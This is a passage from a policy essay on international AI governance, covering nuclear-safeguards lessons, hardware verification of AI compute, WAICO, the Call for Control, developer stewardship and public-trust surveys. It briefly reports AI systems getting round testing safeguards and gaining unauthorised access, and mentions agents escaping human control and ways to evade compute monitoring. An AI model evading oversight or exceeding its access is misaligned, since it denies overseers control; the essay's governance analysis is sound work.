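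This worked well in South Africa, which joined the NPT in 1991 and declared its nuclear material. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining. Inspectors used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to estimate how much weapons-grade uranium it could have made, and found the declaration consistent with that estimate. South Africa's government had a strong reason to open its files because it wanted other countries to believe it.

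The system failed in Iraq, which had also joined the NPT. During the 1980s inspectors regularly visited the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in places it had not declared, including other buildings at Tuwaitha. The agency learned how far this had gone only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept inspectors with much wider powers. In 1997 the Board approved an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit more places and take more samples, but each country chooses whether to sign it.

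Catching a cheat may not be enough either. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium samples did not match its declaration, and the agency's Board reported the country to the Security Council the following year. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The NPT also does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept these inspections, even though they have the most to inspect. They have volunteered some civilian sites, but an AI agency could not copy this arrangement, because it would need to inspect the countries with the most advanced models.

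### What AI inspectors could check

Rost's objection that AI inspectors would have no centrifuges to count is a little too pessimistic about hardware. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of using hardware to monitor AI, verify promises or enforce rules, on a scale from ready now to speculative. Countries could start using several straight away, but those a treaty would need most are among the least mature.

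Chips are AI's closest equivalent to nuclear material. Fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023, so a register that followed each chip from factory to scrapyard would need engineering work but no scientific breakthrough. Inspectors could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers quickly can't be far away. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million to set up and run such a system for several years. The system would locate chips but wouldn't show what they are computing.

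Inspectors could visit data centres today without any new technology. Power use and heat would help them find large undeclared sites, making it harder for a country to hide an AI programme as Iraq hid its nuclear weapons programme before 1991. However, climate simulations also use a lot of power, and nobody has published figures on how often inspectors would mistake them for AI training.

Training runs are much harder to check. Software has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but researchers have not systematically tested it against an operator who is trying to fool it. Another approach is to count calculations on the chip. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters, but engineers designed them for finding bugs, and an owner can access them through the chip's software. There is no working prototype of a meter that resists tampering.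 Leading chip firms might need 18 months to four years to develop one, and it would take another four years for enough chips with the meter to come into use.

A developer might instead prove how it trained a model. It would save copies of the weights at intervals, and inspectors would rerun a few stretches of the training to see whether they got the same result. This is quite close to auditing accounts of nuclear material. But the methods are still immature, and the developer and the inspectors would need a computer cluster that both trusted with valuable secrets.

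Even a perfect measure of training compute could miss a dangerous model. A company can use a large model to train a smaller one that stays below the limit, or let a model do more of its computing when it answers questions. Start-ups have also trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds. These models are far smaller than frontier models, but if the method scales up, inspectors may have no single large site to visit.

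Tests of the finished model would come closer to measuring the danger. Some chips have secure areas that could eventually let a developer prove that it ran an agreed test and got a particular result, without revealing the model's weights. According to Ansari, the current versions do not work across many AI chips at once, so they can't prove much about a frontier training run. Proof that a test was run also doesn't show that the test was a good one.

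The agency's board would need a threshold for AI equivalent to the 8 kilograms of plutonium used in nuclear safeguards. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A plutonium bomb needs about as much plutonium as it did in 1970, but the computing used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed limit on computing soon covers models that are no longer unusual.

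For enforcement, engineers have proposed chips that slow down or stop unless a regulator renews their licence. This could avoid Security Council vetoes. But whoever could switch off other countries' chips would have enormous power over those countries, and many governments would refuse to buy chips on those terms. Several governments could share control of the licences, though nobody has worked out in detail how.

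Ansari argues that the hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors are likely to notice tampering. That seems right for chips and data centres, where large-scale cheating would probably leave traces. The argument is less reassuring for training runs, because tamper-resistant meters could be five and a half to eight years away, and more countries may be making advanced chips by then.

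### The Call for Control

Some governments want to start work on an agency anyway. On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It warned that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and it made three requests:

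1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted testing.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore a new institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

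Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed. They included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Hindustan Times noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list, which remains open for signature. The American absence is unsurprising after Kratsios's speeches. Britain's and France's absences are harder to explain, since both countries urged the Security Council to strengthen AI governance two days later.

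No leading frontier developer comes from any of the 20 countries, but the group still has leverage. The European Commission can already demand information from developers who sell in Europe. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips.

The Call's wording is much weaker than its title. "Explore" commits nobody, and the proposed institution would convene states when a model crossed a threshold rather than stop the model. The Call also asks companies for mandatory testing without specifying who would require it. A careful company that tests its own models can't force its rivals to do the same.

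Guterres welcomed the Call, which resembles his November request to the Security Council. But the signatories have not announced an agency, a set of thresholds or a date for treaty talks.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has moved faster with a different kind of organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) that 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, signed its founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* listed 37 members in August, and the number later rose to 38.

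The treaty limits WAICO to civilian AI, according to an article-by-article analysis by the legal scholar Magliveras (2026). WAICO is meant to match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, help them train people, encourage open-source software, support the UN's work on AI governance, and align national strategies, rules and technical standards. None of these tasks involves testing frontier models or inspecting data centres.

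WAICO has two main organs, a Secretariat and a Council that makes the decisions. At least two-thirds of the members must attend a decision-making session. They try to reach consensus, and if they can't, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 could hold a meeting and 18 of them could carry a vote if nobody abstained. These rules give China no veto, unlike those of the UN Security Council, but China hosts the headquarters and will probably supply much of the technology.

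Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the classes of the Universal Postal Union, adjusted partly for what they can afford. WAICO may also earn money from its projects and accept funds from other governments, companies and individuals, if the Council approves and the money does not distort its aims. AI companies could easily use such funding to seek favourable standards, so much will depend on how strict the Council is. Any state can apply to join, and a member can leave with a year's notice.

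It is unclear whether the treaty, which needs only three ratifications, is in force. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes China as the first member to approve it. The Russian news site Vesti reported on 18 November that Russia's government had accepted it too. Another Russian site, Klerk.ru, lists 26 November as the treaty's effective date, but it lists the same date for Russia's own decree and does not name a third country that has ratified. WAICO may therefore still need one more ratification before it legally exists.

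### Partner or rival of the UN

China presents WAICO as supporting the UN. Guterres attended the signing, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling it a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi Jinping proposed in 2023. He added that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that every nation needed a say. He may have meant this as praise for WAICO's open membership, but it is also a fair warning to WAICO itself, because one country designed it.

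Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, see a second centre of AI governance beginning to form. They compared 15 organisations, agreements and other initiatives by their membership rules and priorities. Western-led bodies tended to choose members with similar values and to concentrate on rights and safety. UN bodies were open to everyone but put more weight on human rights than China does. Only WAICO and the Chinese initiative behind it combined open membership with an emphasis on sovereignty and development. When they scored WAICO in June, it had little more than a name, a host city and a statement of purpose. The treaty has since added voting rules and a way of raising money.

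Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) treats the organisation as part of a Chinese bid to write the world's AI rules, helped by the popularity of Chinese models that anyone can download. China has also promised about 5,000 training places through regional groups. Engineers who learn on Chinese models may well prefer Chinese standards. But that advantage could shrink, because Chinese officials have reportedly discussed whether to stop foreigners from downloading the best models.

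In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, one contributor suggests that rule-making may be the wrong starting point for understanding WAICO. The treaty supports this view. For now WAICO looks most like the Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues described. Many countries want that kind of help from anyone who will provide it, and the UN is too short of money to have much ground for objecting.

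A real conflict with the UN is more likely over standards. Both China and the signatories of the Call want AI to stay under human control, but Chatham House points out that in China this effectively means control by Communist Party bodies. If WAICO's members adopted a Chinese standard and supported it together in the General Assembly, they would start with 38 of the 193 votes. Magliveras would largely blame the UN for any such takeover, because it left the job undone.

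### Whether to wait for the United States and China

The law professor Simon Chesterman and the computer scientist Wendy Hall both took part in the UN's advisory group on AI. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), they propose an agency that would begin with willing states, scientists, civil society and responsible companies. It would gather evidence, support common tests and incident reports, help governments train regulators and give them a trusted place to share information about serious risks. It would not license every model. Chesterman and Hall accept that the United States and China will be indispensable in the long run but don't think either should be able to delay the agency's launch.

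They were replying partly to Sam Altman, whose *Financial Times* article had called for a forum led by the United States without mentioning the UN. Altman's forum would have better access to the companies, at least at first. But it would depend on one government's continued interest, and developing countries would have little reason to see it as theirs.

Most of the work that Chesterman and Hall describe could go ahead without the United States or China. The agency might get some authority over American models by lending testers to the European Commission, which can already order evaluations. The Commission's powers would help less with a model that a developer kept for its own use in California. The agency could also practise inspections in willing countries such as the United Arab Emirates, which is building a very large AI data centre with American companies.

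The plan for willing states doesn't solve the problem of verification. The American and Chinese governments each want to know what the other country's laboratories are training, and inspectors who can visit only Norway and Singapore can't tell them. If the two powers ever agreed to slow down, each would need evidence that the other was keeping its word, and they would probably want to write the inspection rules themselves. An agency that had already set the rules without them might get in the way.

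Waiting is also risky. Nobody knows when the two governments will be ready to talk, and an agency founded after a disaster would spend its first years hiring staff and arguing about tests. The nuclear precedent gives some support for starting early. France and China already had nuclear weapons when the NPT came into force, but they did not join until 1992, and the inspectors gained two decades of experience in the meantime. However, the United States and the Soviet Union had drafted the treaty together, so the precedent supports letting countries join late more than it supports starting without either leading country.

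The willing states should probably start now with tests, incident reports and trial inspections, and leave checks on American and Chinese training runs to a later treaty written with both countries. They would need to avoid an entry rule that permanently excludes China, such as the test of shared democratic values that some Western AI bodies apply. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa have signed both the Call and the WAICO treaty, so at least three governments see no need to choose between them.

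## Oversight shared among developers, coalitions and networks

Inspectors are unlikely to visit both American and Chinese AI data centres soon, and some people think no single public body should be in charge of AI even if one could be. Some would leave day-to-day stewardship with the companies that build frontier models and have outsiders check their work. Others would accept a regime complex, in which many institutions share stewardship and none is in overall charge.

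Both arrangements already exist in part. Anthropic and OpenAI have opened some of their internal work to independent evaluators, and various summits, treaties and networks deal with different aspects of AI. On 9 November 2026, several governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris intended to connect some of these efforts.

### Why leave it to developers

The people who train a model are usually the first to learn what it can do. They can test unfinished versions, examine the model's internal workings and watch how their own staff use it. The American government learned of the weaknesses in cryptography that concerned the NSA because OpenAI and Anthropic had found and reported them.

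A company can also block an account or withdraw a model within hours, whereas a regulator may have to collect evidence, hear the company's side and defend its order in court. The difference is greatest for models that a developer uses only for its own research, since many product rules apply only when a company puts a product on the market.

Developers have some reasons to be careful, because a disaster would bring lawsuits, drive away customers and probably lead to stricter laws. However, a company would suffer only part of the harm from a disaster but most of the losses from a delay, because its competitors could release their models first. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said at the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026 that safety should not be left to technology companies, and he called for an international forum on safeguards, SecurityWeek reported.

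Developers would therefore need some protection from commercial pressure to be credible stewards. They have tried to get it by changing who controls them and by letting outsiders see more of what they do.

### Trusts, founders and foundations

Shareholders in an ordinary company elect its directors, who can dismiss a chief executive for putting safety ahead of profit. Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 describes a structure that largely prevents this. According to Fortune, a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. A single share, held through a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. Their control ends once fewer than three of them remain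 in the holding company for 90 days.

If investors wanted Anthropic to release a model that its safety staff thought dangerous, they could not outvote the founders or replace most of the directors. But no voting rule could stop them from selling their shares, and selling would make it harder for the company to raise money for chips.

The structure also gives a great deal of power to a few people whom the public did not choose. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said the trustees would elect their own successors. The trust's power over the board has no end date, but the company can amend the arrangement. In Scharpf's terms, Anthropic may earn output legitimacy if the trustees make good decisions, but it has almost no input legitimacy.

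The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints the directors of OpenAI's business and can remove them. It received about 26 percent of the business when the company restructured in October 2025. Its safety committee can require the company to hold back a model. OpenAI made commitments of this kind to the attorneys general of California and Delaware before the restructuring, so two elected officials have some basis for intervening if the company breaks them. That gives the public a little more protection than Anthropic's trust, which depends on the company's own documents. But when OpenAI restructured, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the business, so the directors were largely supervising themselves.

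On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board overruled the people running the business and dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Many of them expected to sell shares soon, at a price that depended on the company staying intact. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

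OpenAI's board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but the staff and Microsoft had enough power to reverse the decision. This is an imperfect test of a safety board, because the directors did not accuse Altman of releasing a dangerous model, but a board that blocked a very profitable release would probably face similar pressure.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

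In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests whether AI systems deceive people, while Transluce and Goodfire develop ways to understand how models work inside. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These evaluators may see more than government testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute do. Someone who works alongside a company's staff is more likely to notice if its public report leaves out an awkward result.

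The comparison with banking is less convincing because bank examiners have more power than METR. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and the agency that employs them can order the bank to change. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic let it in, and the most METR can do about a dangerous model is publish what it knows.

Some limits on publication are legitimate, but companies also have a reason to treat embarrassing information as confidential. OpenAI can only ask for a delay, but an evaluator that hopes to keep its access may find it hard to refuse. A delay of a few weeks could be long enough for the company to release the model. Evaluators would help by disclosing how much text a company had removed, and an independent party would help by settling disputes over removals.

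### The White House accord

Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In this one-page document each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
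2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor that assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Large companies already check their accounts in much the same way, and it doesn't always work. Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, had an audit committee and a well-known outside auditor, Arthur Andersen. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for services other than the audit. In 2002 Congress set up a board to inspect auditors and restricted what else they could sell to the companies they audited.

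The White House accord has no equivalent protection. It doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, and it contains no penalties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

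The accord has the advantage of including Google, Meta and xAI, which are missing from the Paris declaration. Its signatories also agreed that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law as the technology develops. A legislature that did so could specify who picks the auditor and what happens to a company that ignores the findings.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, ten days after the accord, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

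The three researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported hearing that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because most of the evidence is inside OpenAI. The company needs rules about secrets, because if any employee could hand any document to an evaluator, the company would have good reason to show evaluators less. METR became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors about five weeks later, so OpenAI evidently did not object to working with METR in general.

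But evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look. Other researchers now know that a disagreement about how to share this information can end in dismissal, and some will probably say less, even if OpenAI applied its rules fairly. As the employer, the company also had the final say in a dispute that was partly about its own conduct. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager, but not those who report one to private evaluators such as METR. Legislators could fix this by letting staff speak freely to approved evaluators who must keep technical secrets.

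### The argument for many institutions

Even with good evaluators, developer stewardship leaves most decisions to a few companies. Supporters of a regime complex want governments and international bodies to share those decisions, without putting one body in charge of everything.

Klein and Patrick (2024), in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the problems AI creates are too varied, and affect too many different actors, for one global institution to handle. They point to climate change, where no institution can give orders to the rest. Governments have a main treaty, a separate treaty on the ozone layer, a scientific panel, several funds and development banks, and smaller groups of large economies, while cities and companies have their own coalitions.

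Klein and Patrick think shared oversight suits AI partly because several jobs that require different skills need doing at once, including explaining the science to governments, spreading access to poorer countries and restricting military uses. Membership can also vary. Every country might help decide how to share the benefits of AI, while a smaller group that trust one another exchange sensitive test results. Companies could have formal seats where their knowledge is essential. Countries can also start with voluntary agreements and make some binding later, which is faster than waiting for a treaty.

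Klein and Patrick also warn that, without coordination, institutions may duplicate some work and leave other work undone, and governments become harder to hold to account. They add that a dissatisfied country can go "forum shopping", choosing whichever body suits it best, or found a rival one. They suggest that countries agree on shared principles early and include rivals where possible, as Britain did when it invited China to its AI safety summit in 2023.

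Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Should the UN govern global AI?*. They note that building a body like the IAEA took decades. They propose that the UN bring together a wider group of countries than anyone else can and help spread access to AI, without displacing the other efforts.

### One body or many

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) tempers this enthusiasm. It compares how central and scattered institutions have performed in other fields, and finds that a central body usually has more political weight. The World Trade Organization became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with its rules. Environmental institutions have no comparable centre, and their treaties have sometimes worked against each other. For example, the Montreal Protocol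 of 1987 encouraged companies to replace ozone-damaging gases with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to phase these down until 2016.

One body is also cheaper to run and easier to take part in. A poor country may be able to send a good negotiator to one AI meeting but not to a dozen. Separate institutions have to compete for the same few machine-learning experts.

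On the other hand, central bodies are slow to set up. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 percent. In the trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38 percent cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. Eleven years would be a very long time in AI, since language models could barely put a sentence together a decade ago, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

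Cihon and colleagues also worry that a central institution could be brittle. Lobbyists would have a single target, and a public failure could discredit better proposals for years. An institution that survived but achieved little might be worse, because it would stand in the way of a replacement. But a system of many bodies can favour the powerful too, since a large company or state can afford to send people to every meeting.

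The last problem is that strict rules tend to drive countries away, so an agreement that everyone will accept tends to be weak. Negotiators left most legal obligations out of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, and the United States later left anyway. A strict AI agency could easily lose the United States and China, while an agency that both liked might have very little to enforce. With several separate agreements, each country could join the ones it accepted.

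Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could do better than a scattered system, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than having none. They recommend watching whether the scattered institutions organise themselves or prove inadequate. That test is still sensible, and there is now more to apply it to.

### The parts already in place

In 2023, the G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through its Hiroshima process. The OECD collects and publishes companies' own accounts of how they follow the code. Outsiders can compare the companies' claims, but the OECD does not send anyone to check them.

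In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including one from China, went further. They promised to publish the level of risk each considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. However, each company sets its own level, so a cautious developer may stop where a competitor continues.

Informal groups like the G7 also depend on their largest members. Shortly before America's closest allies came to the Évian summit to discuss joint rules for AI, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals, including those allies' citizens, from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models. SecurityWeek reported that French President Emmanuel Macron was glad the US government recognised the danger but criticised its response as nationalist.

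In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty is also open to countries outside Europe, and the United States, Canada and Japan have signed it. Countries that ratify it must assess AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and give people a way to challenge harmful decisions. But the treaty does not cover national defence, and it lets countries exempt their national security work and choose how to apply it to private companies. It is better suited to addressing harms such as bias in a benefits system than to dealing with an AI agent that has escaped human control.

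A network of national AI institutes and similar offices does most of the technical work. It began in 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members run tests together and compare their methods, because two laboratories can get different results from the same model if they prompt or score it differently. They have also tested models in several languages, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili. The network has no authority over developers, and China did not join it at the start, but it gives British and American testers a reason to keep working together when their governments disagree.

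### The Paris declaration

Macron brought many of these approaches together in a meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026. About 50 people, including Altman, Amodei and Yoshua Bengio, took part, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the French presidency considers the call the first declaration to combine commitments from AI companies in support of a coordinated international response to the risks of frontier models.

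Official lists of the countries that signed the Paris declaration on AI safety and security differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The declaration was open to new signatures, which may explain the difference. Britain's account, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), mentions that the prime minister joined the discussion but not that he signed anything.

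Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia. Canada's list also includes the Japanese company Sakana AI and four civil society groups, among them Bengio's organisation, LawZero. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting but that the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

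The signatories made three sets of commitments. The first is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misuse in cyberattacks or weapons and the loss of human control. Signatories will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a shared public repository. If they do, a hospital or a small country could compare models without interpreting each company's report. The declaration gives the network of AI institutes a role in this work.

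The second set concerns responsibility. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have a way to shut a model down, even during training or internal use. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them much room to refuse. Governments recognised that the law needs to make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

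Under the third, governments and companies will share information about serious incidents and work towards common ways of classifying them. They will also consider whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and the developers accepted that their internal reporting lines should protect researchers. OpenAI signed this exactly a month after it announced the dismissals.

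The French and Dutch versions list verification among the matters on which the signatories want quick results, but the Canadian version leaves it out. None of the versions creates inspectors or sets a level of risk at which everyone must stop. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that the declaration lacks teeth. The law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau says in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he has nothing against the text but that it will not work without regulators to follow it up.

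He is probably right about any company that finds the promises expensive to keep. For the others, common test formats and incident categories could be quite valuable, because regulators would need both to write good rules. By Cihon and colleagues' test, the declaration is modest evidence that scattered institutions can organise themselves, since it builds on existing work. But the White House accord has its own promises and different signatories, and China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, so these institutions are not all converging on the same arrangement.

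### Who answers for a failure

The main objection to shared oversight is that nobody is answerable when it fails. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers. The developer could say that an outside evaluator had approved its controls, and the evaluator could say that it had tested only what its agreement covered. The national institute could say that it had no power to stop the release, and the signatories of the Paris declaration could say that the declaration was not binding. All of them could be telling the truth, which would leave the patients with nobody to hold responsible.

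Governments may also be reluctant to blame companies they depend on. Canada signed the declaration alongside Cohere, having recently announced a $1.6 billion investment in the company. If Cohere broke its promises, Canada would face an awkward choice.

Defenders of a regime complex reply that a single steward can also avoid blame, or answer mainly to its donors, as the World Bank did. They think it matters more that each task has an owner whom the affected people can challenge. One body can test models, another can license them and a court can award damages, as long as everyone knows who does what. The Paris declaration is a step in this direction because it ties each participant's responsibility to its role.

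Supporters of shared oversight can also argue that overlap protects against the failure of any one regulator. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on behalf of the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The second crash was on 10 March 2019. China grounded the aircraft the next day, European regulators did so on 12 March, and the FAA waited until 13 March. If the FAA had been the world's only aviation regulator, the aircraft would have kept flying longer.

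This is a persuasive defence of having several regulators, but each of those regulators had the legal power to ground aircraft. Most institutions in AI's regime complex can only publish, advise or complain. Adding more of them would make it more likely that somebody notices a danger, but not much more likely that anybody stops it.

A coordinator could at least show where the gaps are. Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has talked to other leaders about a "technology stability" board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. That board has no legal power over its members, but it agrees on standards for financial regulators and publishes reports on which countries have adopted them. An AI version could keep a public list of who is responsible for testing, licensing and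 emergency shutdowns in each country, though many entries would be blank at first.

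## Whom the public and AI researchers trust

A steward of AI will sometimes have to make unpopular decisions, which people are more likely to accept from a body they trust. Opinion surveys may therefore help in choosing a steward, but the American adults and machine-learning researchers who rated several candidates gave nearly opposite ratings to the armed forces and the UN. More recent polls cover many more countries but mostly leave out those two institutions.

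### The military and the UN

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports on an online survey of 2,000 American adults that the polling company YouGov ran in June 2018. Respondents rated their confidence in organisations "to develop AI in the best interests of the public" and, in a separate question, to "manage the development and use of AI" in the public's best interests. Each question had its own list of 15 organisations, and each person rated a random five from each list, from 0 (no confidence) to 3 (a great deal).

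About half of the respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers (50 percent) and the US military (49 percent) to develop AI. For managing AI, no organisation had that level of confidence from a majority of respondents, with tech companies at 41 percent and the federal government at 26 percent.

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, put a similar question to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They emailed 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 answered at least part of the survey. They asked respondents to suppose that an organisation could "strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI" and to rate, also from 0 to 3, how much they trusted it to do so in the best interests of the public.

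The table shows the average scores, with a dash where the survey left an organisation out.

| Organisation | US public, 2018: develop AI | US public, 2018: manage AI | Researchers, 2019: shape AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military | 1.56 | – | 0.73 |
| University researchers | 1.56 | – | – |
| Non-governmental scientific organisations | – | 1.35 | 2.12 |
| International research bodies such as CERN | 1.42 | 1.27 | 2.08 |
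| European Union | – | – | 1.98 |
| United Nations | – | 1.06 | 1.74 |
| NATO | 1.17 | – | – |
| National Security Agency | 1.28 | – | – |
| US government | 1.16 | 1.05 | 0.94 |
| Microsoft | 1.40 | 1.24 | 1.43 |
| Google | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| Facebook | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.58 |

The public and AI researchers differed most over the military. It tied for most trusted among the public, while researchers rated it below "not too much trust", although their score comes from only 56 people, all working in the United States. Researchers also rated the UN 0.68 points higher than the public did. The two groups' ratings of Google and Microsoft were much closer.

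Opposition to weapons work probably explains much of the researchers' distrust of the military. Zhang and colleagues found that 58 percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6 percent strongly opposed work on military logistics. Thirty-one percent said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on such weapons. This matters for a defence research agency because it depends on outside scientists. But neither survey included a question about DARPA, and a researcher who would never build a weapon might still accept its money to study interpretability.

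The UN was not the researchers' favourite either, since they preferred the EU and scientific bodies. But researchers with first degrees from American and Chinese universities rated it similarly, giving it averages of 1.73 and 1.85 respectively, while they gave the Chinese government 0.14 and 1.30. Each average comes from between 14 and 27 people, so this is only a hint that both sides might accept the UN as a global steward.

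Zhang and Dafoe asked the American public about the military only as a developer of AI and about the UN only as a manager, so the two were never rated on the same question. Most of the organisations rated in both roles scored between 0.09 and 0.16 points lower for managing AI than for developing it. If the military's score fell by that much, it would still be well above the UN's. It might fall further, because people who trust the armed forces to build AI may not want them to supervise a hospital's software.

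Both surveys also predate ChatGPT by several years, so opinions may have changed a good deal since.

### What Americans say now

In October 2026, Navigator Research asked Americans to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Forty-eight percent chose independent experts from outside both government and the AI industry, and 33 percent chose a new federal agency similar to the FDA. AI companies and an international organisation, "such as one run by the United Nations", each got 21 percent. Seventeen percent trusted nobody on the list.

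YouGov's *Foreign Policy and the Military* (2026), a late-May poll of 1,104 adult US citizens, found that 55 percent had a favourable opinion of the UN, about the same as for NATO. Some of them may like the UN's work on food aid or peacekeeping but see no reason to give it stewardship of AI as well. Others might accept it as a regulator but have three choices they like better.

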